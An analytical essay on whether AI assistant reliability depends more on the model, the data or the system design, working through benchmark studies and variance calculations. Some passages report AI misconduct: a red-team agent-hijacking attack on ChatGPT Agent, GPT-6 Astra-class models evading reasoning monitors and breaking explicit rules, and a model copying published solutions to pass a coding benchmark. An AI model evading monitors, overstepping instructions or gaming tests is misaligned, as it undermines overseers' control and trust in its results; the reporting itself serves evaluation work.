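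Attackers can exploit the way a system's parts interact. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The team found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked them. When the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. Someone who tested only the software or only the model could easily have concluded that the product was safe.

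Guo and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's performance depends on the combination of model and harness, because the model does not determine what information it sees, which actions it may take, where the system stores its work or how anyone checks the result.

A sound design therefore assumes that both the model and the data will sometimes fail. Suppose the refund assistant proposes the wrong amount in 10% of cases. A better model or cleaner records might cut that to 5%. A separate check that catches nine out of ten wrong proposals would cut it to 1%, whether the errors came from the model or the records. This works only if the check doesn't share the assistant's mistakes. A second model that reads the same outdated policy will approve the same wrong refund. Payment software that sends every refund above a fixed amount to a manager is a more independent check, although someone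 has to keep that amount up to date as well.

The design view can become too general to guide decisions, since a company told that "everything matters" still has to decide what to fix first. It is also testable only when it predicts that the effect of changing one part will depend on the others, for instance that a new model will help a lot in one harness and hardly at all in another.

The other weakness is that some safeguards become less effective as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to try. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI warned that monitoring and sandboxing (confining a system to a closed environment) could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.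 A design that is safe with this year's model may fail with next year's, so people who favour the design view still need to consider the model.

### Where the three views really disagree

The disagreement is partly about what "depends more" means. A company that left its documents unchanged from 2023 to 2026 would probably have seen its assistant improve a great deal because it received better models. Yet at almost any point in those years, correcting the documents might have been the quickest way to remove errors. People who think in years therefore tend to credit the model, while those planning the next quarter tend to credit the data. People who favour the design view often judge instead by how much harm follows when a part fails.

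People also disagree about whether stronger models catch the errors in bad data or only repeat them more convincingly. One could test this by measuring whether the gap in accuracy between clean and flawed data shrinks as models improve.

Such evidence can be hard to interpret. In one experiment, Anthropic gave its data assistant thousands of past database queries and confirmed that the assistant read them before answering. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, although the queries contained the answer to about 80% of the questions the assistant got wrong. Anthropic concluded that it needed to organize the information better. Someone who favours the model view could reply that a better model would have used the information as it was.

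The three camps also expect different results from a study of failures in real deployments. Mishra would expect most failures to trace back to data. But the results depend on what investigators count as a cause. If they count every change that would have prevented a failure such as AISI's July incident, the shares of failures attributed to model, data and design can add up to far more than 100%. If they must name a single cause, they may choose the one they know best or can most easily fix. Leveson criticizes the search for a single root cause largely for this reason.

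Finally, the camps disagree about whether security can rest on the model. Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts to mislead it, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 300 times then has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that relied on the model alone would need a failure rate so low that even automated attacks rarely succeed. GPT-6 Astra sometimes broke an explicit rule even when nobody was trying to mislead it.

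Souly and colleagues conclude that defences outside the model are becoming more important. Advocates of the data view would start by restricting who can write to the corpus and memory. This could stop a planted document, but not a model that oversteps its instructions unprompted. Advocates of the design view would limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. Those limits would have to hold against models that are getting better at bypassing them.

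## How to measure what each part contributes

A company has at least four ways to test whether reliability depends more on data than on the model. It can work out which part accounts for more of the variation in results, how much each part would help if it were perfect, which part caused more of the failures, or where the same money would improve reliability more. It can reach different conclusions about the same system depending on which measure it uses.

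### Four measures applied to one assistant

Suppose a company tests its refund assistant on 100 questions. With the current model and documents, the assistant answers 60 correctly. Switching to a newer model raises the score to 75. Deleting outdated policies instead raises it from 60 to 65, and making both changes raises it to 80.

The model accounts for most of the variation among these four scores. Switching models changes the score by 15 points, and tidying the documents changes it by 5. Statisticians compare the squares of such effects, so the model's share is 15² / (15² + 5²), or 90%.

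The documents matter more if the company measures what a perfect version of each part would add. An employee finds the right, current document for each question and gives it to the old model, which then answers 90 questions correctly. To imitate a perfect model, an expert answers the questions using only the passages the assistant retrieved. She gets 80 right because the passages for the other 20 lack the information needed. Perfect documents would therefore add 30 points and a perfect model 20. Deleting old policies added only 5 because most of the problems with the documents remained.

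Tracing failures gives a less definite answer. Of the assistant's 40 failures, perfect documents would fix 30 and a perfect model would fix 20, including 10 that either change would fix. In those 10 cases, the passages include both the old and new refund limits, with dates, and the old model picks the wrong one. An investigator would attribute 75% of all failures to data if they blamed the documents for these 10, or 50% if they blamed the model.

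Suppose the newer model costs an extra $30,000 a year and tidying the documents costs $5,000 a year. The model then costs $2,000 per point gained and the tidying costs $1,000, so the company should probably tidy first, even though the documents account for only 10% of the variation. If the extra cost of the newer model fell by more than half, the company should probably upgrade the model first.

The cost measure suits a company deciding what to do next, if it also knows how large a gain it needs. The test with perfect parts suits a developer who wants to know which part has the most room for improvement. Most published studies report shares of variation, which are easy to misread.

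### How to calculate a share

An ablation changes one part and holds the rest fixed, as Anthropic did when it gave its data assistant thousands of past queries. This measures the effect of one part in one particular system. A factorial experiment tries every combination, such as each model with each retriever, so it can also show whether the effect of one part depends on the other. Researchers then write each score as a sum:

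score = overall mean + model effect + retriever effect + interaction + noise

The effect of a model or a retriever is its average score across all the retrievers or models it was paired with, minus the overall mean. Adding both effects to the overall mean gives the expected score for a model-retriever pair if neither effect depended on the other. The interaction is the difference between that expected score and the pair's actual average. Noise is the difference between a single run and the pair's average, so measuring it requires repeated runs.

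Researchers square the effects before adding them up, because otherwise the effects of above-average and below-average models would cancel out to zero. For each component, they square its value for every score in the grid and add the results to get a "sum of squares". If every combination has the same number of runs, the sums of squares for the four components add up exactly to the total squared deviation of all scores from the overall mean. A component's share is its sum of squares divided by that total.

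Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, published scores that make a good example. They took 830 difficult questions that usually require many web searches and built a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents to answer them from. Because the corpus stays the same, researchers can change the model and the retriever separately. These are the scores of three OpenAI models with BM25, the word-matching formula, and with Qwen3-Embed-8B, an embedding model:

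| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embed-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 20.84 |
| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | 14.21 |
| gpt-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 14.22 |

The overall mean is 48.13. The model effects are −23.13 for gpt-4.1, +8.25 for o3 and +14.88 for gpt-5. The retriever effects are −8.21 for BM25 and +8.21 for the embedding model. Without any interaction, gpt-4.1 with BM25 would score 48.13 − 23.13 − 8.21 = 16.79. It actually scores 14.58, so the interaction for that pair is −2.21.

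Each model's effect appears in two scores, so the model's sum of squares is 2 × (23.13² + 8.25² + 14.88²), or about 1,649. The retriever's is 6 × 8.21², or about 405, and the interaction's is about 15. The model accounts for 80% of the total of about 2,068, the retriever for 20% and the interaction for less than 1%. With only one score per model-retriever pair, the calculation can't separate the interaction from noise.

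The measured contributions of the model and the retriever depend on whether gpt-4.1 is included. With it, the model's share is four times the retriever's, but without it, the same calculation gives the model 18% and the retriever 82%.

The retriever's share rose even though its average gain fell from 16.4 points to 14.2. The share rose because removing gpt-4.1, the weakest model, removed most of the variation between models. o3 and gpt-5 are only 6.6 points apart on average, whereas gpt-4.1 and gpt-5 are 38 points apart. Squaring exaggerates the change, because an effect three times as large gets a share nine times as large.

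A part's share therefore depends on which options researchers compare, and is little evidence of how a single system works. The choice of retrievers to compare affects the share just as much. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller and much weaker model, the best embedding retriever scored 10.36%, another embedding retriever, ReasonIR, scored 9.16%, and BM25 scored just 3.49%. Anyone who compared only the two embedding retrievers would have concluded that the retriever hardly matters.

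The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point about genes and environment in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If all the plants in a greenhouse get the same soil, water and light, nearly all the differences in their height will come from their genes, even though none of them could grow without water. Lewontin compared two men who each lay bricks with two who divide the work, one mixing mortar while the other lays the bricks. Counting bricks shows how much of the wall each man built in the first case, but there is no sensible way to divide the wall between the men in the second, because neither could have built any of it alone.

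If firms all license one of a few leading models, their models will be similar, so the model will account for little of the differences in reliability between their systems. It would account for a much larger share if the comparison also included assistants from 2023.

The tasks also affect the result. The retriever mattered far more in Chen and colleagues' experiment than at Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, although the models could search repeatedly in both. The bank's corpus was small, while Chen and colleagues used more than 100,000 documents, many chosen to resemble the right ones. When they used the full text of each question as the query, BM25's top five results contained only 1.2% of the documents needed, on average, compared with 14.5% for the embedding model. Finding the right document is probably a much bigger problem in a large corpus where many of the wrong documents look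 similar to it.

Even the direction of an interaction can depend on the unit of measurement. The better retriever helped gpt-4.1 most in percentage points, which suggests that good search matters less as models improve. But it removed 24% of gpt-4.1's errors, 28% of o3's and 32% of gpt-5's, which suggests the opposite. Both calculations are correct, but percentage points are more useful to a company that pays for each wrong answer, because they show how many wrong answers disappear.

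### Perfect evidence, costs and flawed tests

The same experiment shows how the other measures work. Chen and colleagues gave gpt-4.1 all the documents needed for each question, so it didn't have to search. It answered 93.49% of the questions correctly, 79 percentage points more than when it searched with BM25. Replacing gpt-4.1 with gpt-5 and keeping BM25 added 41 points. By this measure, having all the needed documents helps nearly twice as much as using the better model, even though the model accounts for 80% of the variation in the table.

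The comparison somewhat understates the model's contribution, because it compares supplying all the evidence with switching from gpt-4.1 to gpt-5, which is better but not perfect. Searching well is also partly the model's job. With BM25, gpt-5 searched about 23 times per question and gpt-4.1 about 10 times. Giving a model all the evidence removes that work, so some of the improvement attributed to the documents could also come from a better model that searches more. The result also doesn't apply to every kind of task. Finding the facts is most of the difficulty in Chen and colleagues' questions, but Shi and colleagues' banking tasks stayed hard even with every document supplied, because the model also had to apply complicated rules.

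Improving the retriever is clearly less expensive than upgrading the model. Running gpt-4.1 on the whole test cost $106.96 with BM25 and $89.81 with the embedding model, because better results meant fewer searches and less text to process. By switching to the embedding model, the company would gain 21 points and save $17. Keeping BM25 and switching to gpt-5 would cost another $293, or about $7 per point gained. These figures cover only the charges for the language models, so the retriever's computing costs could cancel the saving. They also leave out the staff time to install either upgrade.

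Tracing failures requires a reliable test as well as a careful investigator. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people reviewed each question that gpt-4.1 got wrong despite having all the evidence, and confirmed that the documents were sufficient, so the remaining failures came from the model. Tests of programming agents have often been less reliable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 731 tasks from a popular test in which agents fix problems in real software. In one task, two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". An investigator who saw only the scores would have blamed the model or its harness.

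Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They also found that a leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 tasks it appeared to solve. When they blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of these. The 114 tasks it no longer solved make up about 16% of the test, which is larger than many gaps that researchers attribute to a better model or harness.

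Language models also make mistakes when they investigate failures. Dan and colleagues used them to look for faulty tasks, partly by having one read the records of failed runs and decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. Human engineers then checked every claim and rejected the claims against 45 tasks. A company that uses a language model to classify its assistant's failures should therefore have people check at least a sample of the classifications.

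### What happens when the harness changes

The same formula works with harnesses in place of retrievers. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The 107 tasks involved calculating clinical scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data or doing hospital administration in a web browser. Every model ran every task in every harness three times, with the same time limit.

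The model accounted for 58% of the variation on average across the four kinds of task, the harness for 12%, and their interaction for 12%. The remaining 18% came from differences between repeated runs. These shares varied a lot by task. For finding facts in patient histories, the harness accounted for 25% and the model for 47%. For processing clinical data, repeated runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model, because success was so rare that one or two lucky runs could noticeably change a system's score.

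Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, found almost the opposite. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, running each combination twice. Changing the model within a harness moved the score by at most 5 points, but changing the harness moved it by 8.5 points for two of the models and 13 for the third. They report 7.8 times as much variance between harnesses as between models. Applying the formula above to their scores attributes about 88% to the harness, about 3% to the model, and the rest to interaction and noise.

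Much of this disagreement is explained by which models and harnesses each study compared. Zhang and colleagues picked models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard, which has the same effect as dropping gpt-4.1 from the earlier example. They also built harnesses that differed widely. The simplest could not compress a long context or recover from errors, while the most elaborate checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues compared models of quite different ability in harnesses that people already use, so their models varied more and their harnesses probably varied less.

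The result can change depending on which models are included. In the MedicalHarness data on patient histories, the variance between harnesses was 0.64 times the variance between models when Wang and colleagues included all five models, but 1.45 times when they included only three.

Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. This comparison is reasonable for a company choosing among the leading models, but it doesn't show that a cheap model in an excellent harness would match them. They also found that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Some reversals may be due to chance, since many gaps between models were no more than three points on a test of 100 tasks.

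Public leaderboards show even larger differences, although the comparisons are less controlled. Zhang and colleagues report that on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks with SWE-Agent, a harness made for programming, and 34% with a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. These gaps are partly due to using a harness that wasn't designed for programming. The set also has only 50 tasks, so each 34-point gap is a difference of 17 tasks.

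Dan and colleagues found that, for models with openly available weights, changing the harness affected cost more than accuracy on their corrected test. The test may have become too easy for a better model or harness to raise accuracy much. Nine of the eleven systems in their main comparison solved more than 90% of the tasks, and the best solved 99.4%. The gap between the best and worst systems was 12 points on all 642 tasks but 45 points on a subset of 51 hard ones.

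Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied whether rankings would hold if the tasks or harness changed. They analysed 22 benchmarks, including nine from HAL, and scored the stability of each ranking from 0 to 1. On the HAL benchmarks, rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore be trustworthy for someone who will use exactly the tested system but be a poor guide to which model would be best in a different harness.

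More tasks would not solve this problem. As the number of tasks grows, the stability of a model ranking approaches

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of harnesses)

If the interaction variance is as large as the model variance and the test uses two harnesses, the limit is 1 / (1 + ½), or about 0.67, even with a million tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the stability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. When the interaction is large, testing the models in more harnesses would help more than adding tasks.

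The combined results from the nine HAL benchmarks do not show whether the model or the harness caused more variation overall. However, there is an estimated 84% probability that changing the harness has a larger effect than changing the model on which individual tasks get solved. Two harnesses can therefore have the same average score but fail on different tasks, so the choice between them could still matter a great deal to a company whose work resembles only some of those tasks. These estimates are uncertain because each HAL benchmark used only two or three harnesses, and on the programming benchmark with the 34-point gaps, almost every model ran in just one.

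Testing one model in different harnesses can also show how much the harness matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The weights were the same in both, so better training can't explain the difference.

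The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models from different companies. For someone who plans to use GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's features, 99.9% may be more relevant. The two scores don't show what share of variation harnesses cause in general, or whether another model would gain as much. OpenAI may have designed the model and the features to work well together, in which case part of the gain comes from the interaction between them.

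### How far harness effects are effects of data

A company that changed its harness in this way would be improving its system's design rather than the governance of its data, because context management determines how much of the current session the model can still use. Nobody corrected a document or removed a false memory to raise GPT-6 Astra's score. Advocates of the data view might still count these results in their favour, because a harness controls what the model sees.

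Many harness effects have even less to do with information. On the clinical calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that harnesses differed mostly in how often they produced an answer. They tested five models on both kinds of task. In eight of the ten model-task pairs, the harnesses' average scores on questions that every harness answered differed by only 0.02 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 0.54. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations.

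Simple changes to the harness software sometimes raised scores a lot without giving the model better records. When Wang and colleagues turned on the ZeroClaw harness's reminder to save the answer to a file, the same model's score on patient histories rose from 0.42 to 0.51. Another harness, Hermes, made models search for a tool before using it. Turning that feature off raised the score on 12 browser tasks from 0.17 to 0.50.

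Wang and colleagues also built their own harness so they could switch off one feature at a time. One feature summarized older parts of a session when the context became too long. Without it, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the browser tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05, and the context overflowed in 67 of 72 attempts. On the patient histories, switching off summaries lowered this model's score by 0.12 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.06.

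Summaries preserve information, so this is closer to an effect of data, but the information comes from the current session, not from stored memory. The researchers had also set a low context limit to trigger summarizing. With the models' normal limits, the existing harnesses summarized in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so summarizing can't explain most of the differences between them.

A harness can also limit how much of a good document the model reads. In the main BrowseComp-Plus tests, the model saw only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each search result. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for opening whole documents, gpt-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%. Qwen3-32B rarely used the tool, and its accuracy rose only from 10.36% to 11.69%. The documents were the same throughout, so the benefit came from better access to them and depended on whether the model used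 the tool.

To test the data view directly, researchers would need to compare well-kept and badly kept versions of the same records, with several models and harnesses. Changing the retriever does not test data governance, because it leaves the corpus unchanged.

In a small experiment of this kind, Chen and colleagues added millions of general web pages to their corpus, increasing it from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million. The effect depended on the retriever. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11% with the embedding retriever but rose from 3.49% to 5.42% with BM25. The fall was probably because some of the new pages displaced useful ones in the search results. Chen and colleagues think accuracy rose with BM25 because the larger corpus gave it a better estimate of which words are rare.

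## Whether stronger models make up for weak retrieval, flawed sources and stale memory

A model can answer from a document only if the document reaches its context. Let s be the chance that the context holds enough evidence to answer a question, a the model's accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

P(correct) = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose the refund assistant has enough evidence for 80% of questions, answers 95% of those correctly, and gets 20% of the rest right through general knowledge or luck. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 80%. A model that never misread its evidence would raise that to only 84%. Keeping the same model and improving the search until it finds enough evidence for 95% of questions would raise it to 91%.

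If the model reads badly, the order reverses, and improving the model helps more than improving search. With a = 0.6, the assistant would start at 52%. A perfect reader would raise that to 84%, while the better search would raise it to only 58%. Shi and colleagues' banking tasks were like this, since even the best model failed most of them when it had every necessary document.

Each percentage point added to s adds (a − b) percentage points to accuracy. A stronger model can make better search more valuable by reading documents better, which raises a, or less valuable by knowing more without them, which raises b. For a company's private facts, b has little room to rise. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked models about invented events, whose details no model could have learned in training. Without documents, the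 models got 1% to 3% right.

The formula also scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. The assistant in the example lacks evidence for 20 questions in every 100 and gets 4 of them right. A model that declined all 20 would be 4 percentage points less accurate, but it could give the company up to 16 fewer wrong answers. Accuracy alone can therefore understate how much a more careful model improves reliability.

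The model also affects s when it can search repeatedly. If each search has a 50% chance of finding the evidence, three independent searches raise s to 0.875. A better retriever that succeeds 70% of the time reaches 0.973 after three searches. Its advantage shrinks from 20 percentage points after one search to about 10 after three. In practice the advantage would shrink less, because searches for the same document tend to fail for the same reason.

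### Finding evidence with a weak retriever

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, measured how much a model affects the evidence it finds. They paired four models with several retrievers on BrowseComp-Plus, the test of 830 hard questions with a fixed corpus. "Evidence found" is the average share of the necessary documents that turned up in any of a model's searches:

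| Model | Evidence found, BM25 | Evidence found, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.58% | 42.91% | 15.18% | 32.89% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.21% | 48.19% | 22.65% | 38.07% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24.12% | 43.14% | 21.69% | 38.55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.08% | 72.77% | 45.06% | 64.70% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the four models, found more evidence and answered more questions correctly with BM25, a simple word-matching search, than the others did with the embedding retriever. A company using BM25 could have gained more here from the better model than from the better retriever. With the embedding retriever, DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched about 29 times per question and GPT-OSS-120B about 25 times, so the number of searches explains little of the difference between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably wrote better queries.

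But the better retriever helped the strongest model most, adding almost 20 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 15 to 18 for the three weaker models. In the scores Chen and colleagues published in 2025, by contrast, the stronger models gained less. So a strong model with a weak retriever can beat weaker models with a good one, yet still miss many questions it would have answered correctly with the better retriever.

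For the three weaker models, missing evidence was the main problem. When Lu and colleagues gave them all the evidence directly, their accuracy rose from 33–39% to 90–95%. The formula implies that GPT-OSS-20B had enough evidence from ordinary search for at most 36% of questions, assuming it read search results as well as it read the evidence given directly. The true share may be somewhat higher, because ordinary search results contain irrelevant documents that can distract a model.

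For a harder corpus in the same study, Lu and colleagues kept the questions in English but divided the evidence documents at random among 12 languages, translating all but the English share. With the embedding retriever, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 75% of its original accuracy, while the weaker models kept 37% to 47%. A multinational company with records in many languages would therefore have good reason to pay for a stronger model. The retriever still mattered, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 48.80% of questions with the embedding retriever and only 18.55% with BM25, which can hardly match English words to a document in Korean.

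Preparing a corpus for retrieval can remove evidence before any search begins. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) split documents into fragments and discarded the very short ones, which is a common practice. The answers to 23 of 500 questions were no longer recoverable with 80-token fragments, compared with 3 with 140-token fragments. No model could have found the missing answers in that corpus, however often it searched.

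### What a better agent did for BM25

Hsu, Yang and Lin thought earlier tests had underrated BM25 because they used poor settings and presented results to the model poorly. For *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (2026), they built an agent with three tools. The first runs a BM25 search, stores up to 1,000 results and shows the model excerpts from the top five. The second lets the model look further down the list, and the third opens a document in portions. Each question has a limit of 300 seconds, and after 210 seconds the agent prompts the model to stop searching and answer.

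On BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-5 answered 74.6% of questions correctly in this agent. It had scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the embedding retriever in Chen and colleagues' original agent. These two scores are slightly higher than the published ones because Hsu and colleagues had a different model grade the same answers. The new agent also cut the cost of the whole test with BM25 from about $400 to $95.

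So the better agent more than made up for the simpler retriever. The comparison doesn't show that BM25 is as good as the embedding retriever, because Hsu and colleagues never ran the embedding retriever in their own agent, where it might also have scored higher.

The rise from 58.3% to 74.6% reflects new BM25 settings, a longer list of results, new tools and the time limit together. Hsu and colleagues tested the settings separately, with gpt-5.4 on 100 questions. One BM25 setting controls how much a document's score rises when it repeats a query word, and another controls the penalty for long documents. With their software's default settings, ten mentions in a document of average length add about 1.7 times as much to the score as one mention. With the new settings, they add about 7.4 times as much, and the penalty for length is much stronger. Many documents in this corpus run to thousands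 of words, and a single mention of a word in one of them means little.

Changing these two numbers raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. The exact gain is uncertain with only 100 questions, and Hsu and colleagues chose the settings using questions from the same test. Still, this is a large gain for a capable model that could search as often as time allowed. gpt-5.4 made about 23 tool calls per question both before and after the change, so it did not compensate for worse results by searching more. The gain supports the view that system design matters, since the model and corpus stayed the same.

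The longer list probably contributed less. The search results included 70.5% of the necessary evidence when the tool returned 5 documents and 95.8% when it returned 1,000. But the share that gpt-5.4 looked at, even as an excerpt, rose only from 70.5% to a peak of 74.7%, with a list of 50. Extra documents don't help if the model stops reading before it reaches them. In this test, Hsu and colleagues measured only the evidence found, so the effect of a longer list on accuracy is unknown.

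With the agent and BM25 settings held fixed, accuracy ranged from 54.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 83.1% for gpt-5.5. That 28-point gap is larger than the effect of the BM25 settings, but it compares a small, cheap model with a leading one. Among OpenAI's larger models, newer versions did not always score higher, with gpt-5 at 74.6%, gpt-5.2 at 70.5% and gpt-5.4 at 73.3%.

The models differed in what they found and how they used it. Claude Haiku 4.5 looked at excerpts from 58% of the necessary documents, Claude Opus 4.7 from 43% and gpt-5.5 from 74%. Yet Opus was 15 points more accurate than Haiku, so it must have made better use of partial evidence or relied more on what it already knew. On questions that gpt-5.5 got right and Opus got wrong, Opus often fixed on a wrong candidate and kept searching for more about it, while gpt-5.5 dropped the candidate and went back to the clues in the question.

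### Searching without a retriever

A strong model may not need a retriever. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, let models search the raw files with ordinary command-line tools, such as grep, which prints every line that contains a given string. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions this way, compared with 69.0% when it used the embedding retriever, and the cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The model also ran in a different harness, Claude Code, so the file tools may not account for all of the improvement.

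Most of the improvement came on questions where the retriever had already found at least some of the key documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 176 questions correctly with the file tools that it had got wrong with the retriever. The retriever had found all the key documents for 59 of these, some for 83 and none for 34. The model got those 59 questions wrong even with every key document available, but answered them correctly when it could search inside the documents for exact phrases and read the surrounding lines.

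The share of evidence found is therefore an imperfect stand-in for s. In a test on 100 questions, the small model GPT-5.4 nano saw on average 28% of the key documents with the file tools and answered 73% of the questions correctly. With the embedding retriever, it saw 57% of the key documents but answered only 45% correctly. Reading one document closely may be enough to answer a question that a model would get wrong after skimming five.

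The method works only while the corpus is fairly small. When Li and colleagues doubled the corpus from 100,000 documents to 200,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls rose from 39 per question to 87. With 400,000 documents, its accuracy was 37.5%, and it ran out of permitted steps on 20 of 100 questions. Without an index prepared in advance, the model has to search the raw files for each question, and the work grows with the corpus. A company that relied on this method might see its assistant get worse as records accumulated, even if the model stayed the same and the records contained no errors.

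### Whether improvements add up

Companies can rarely improve only the model or only retrieval. They usually make several changes at once, and the gains may overlap. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested hundreds of RAG systems that differed in how they searched, split documents, rewrote the question and checked the answer. Based on separate tests, the three changes that improved document ranking most should together have improved it by 47%, but a system that included all three improved it by 17%. One likely reason is that the changes partly fix the same problem. For instance, once a second model has re-sorted the search results, fewer bad results are left for the other changes to remove.

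Chong (2026), in *Three Sides of Retrieval*, ran a smaller factorial experiment on eight documents much like those of an ordinary company, including staff rules and procurement manuals, which ranged from 5 to 195 pages. One change used the documents' headings to find whole sections and added them to the usual fragments. Another had a model check its draft for gaps and search again. On a scale from 1 to 5, the basic system scored 3.72. Using headings raised this to 4.04, checking the draft raised it to 4.10, and both together raised it to 4.22.

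Chong found no statistically significant interaction and describes the two gains as additive. The combined score was slightly below the 4.42 that exact addition would have given, though, and a second experiment also fell slightly short of the sum. With only 24 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate overlap between the gains. The reference answers may also favour the fuller versions, because they came from the system with every feature switched on before a person verified them. Response times differed more clearly than scores. Checking raised the average from 66 seconds to 165, while using headings raised it to only 73. A company whose documents have clear headings can therefore get much of the benefit of checking with little of the delay.

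Chong used two models but averaged their results, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model needs headings less. Levy and colleagues did test something close to this. They took the documents that four of their systems had already retrieved and had two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write answers from them with the same instructions. They then scored each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 1, based on how many of its claims the documents supported:

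| System that retrieved the documents | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED (simplest) | 0.565 | 0.749 | 0.184 |
| STANDARD | 0.758 | 0.833 | 0.075 |
| BALANCED | 0.765 | 0.792 | 0.027 |
| MAX-RELIABLE (most elaborate) | 0.687 | 0.771 | 0.083 |

The gap between the best and worst systems was 0.200 with GPT-5.1 and 0.084 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better overall, also depended less on the system that fetched its documents, as advocates of the model view would predict. Levy and colleagues conclude that a better model and a more elaborate system can partly replace each other.

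The evidence for that conclusion is thin. It comes from two models and 43 questions, and MAX-RELIABLE gained more than BALANCED, so the gains don't fall steadily as the systems become more elaborate. More importantly, faithfulness isn't the same as correctness. Across the systems Levy and colleagues compared, faithfulness had almost no correlation with how well a system ranked the right documents. In the 122 configurations they scored for faithfulness, the choice of embedding model accounted for less than 2% of the variation, while rewriting the question and checking the answer each accounted for more than 20%.

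### How often models misstate what they were given

The scores in the table also show roughly how often a model departs from its documents. With the two best sets of documents, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.83, so about a fifth of the claims in a typical answer lacked support. An unsupported claim may still be true, because the model may have learned it in training. Even a true addition would be a fault in a company's refund assistant, since general knowledge about refunds doesn't include that company's limit.

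An automatic judge, GPT-5.1, assigned these scores, and it makes mistakes. When Levy and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rescore 220 answers, the average barely changed (0.70 instead of 0.73), but the two judges often disagreed about individual answers. Both models that wrote the answers date from 2025, and newer ones may be more faithful.

How a system writes and checks its answers can matter more than which documents it retrieves. In the main tests, where each system used its own instructions and checks, BALANCED scored 0.911 and STANDARD scored 0.739. When GPT-5.1 wrote the answers from each system's documents, using the same instructions for both, the scores were almost equal. BALANCED's lead in the main tests probably came from how it wrote and checked its answers.

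Giving a model more documents can make it worse at using them, even as they contain the correct answer more often. When Muthyam increased the number of retrieved passages from two to five, the share of questions with the correct answer in the context rose from 70% to 80%. But the share answered exactly correctly peaked at 48% with three passages and fell to 37% with five. The model was small and old and could take in only about 500 tokens, so some text may have been cut off, and the numbers don't carry over to current systems. Stronger models can take in far more text, which is one way they make up for imprecise retrieval.

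### When the evidence is present but wrong

The context may also contain a document that answers the question wrongly. A better model then helps only if it has access to information that contradicts the document.

For example, assistants at two companies might each find a single undated policy with a $300 refund limit, which is current at the first company but out of date at the second. If everything else in the two contexts is the same, any model will respond the same way to both. Answering "$300" would be wrong at the second company, while refusing to answer would withhold correct information at the first.

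A stronger model is more likely to try to check recent refunds, but it can do so only if someone has kept those records, connected them to the assistant and given it permission to read them.

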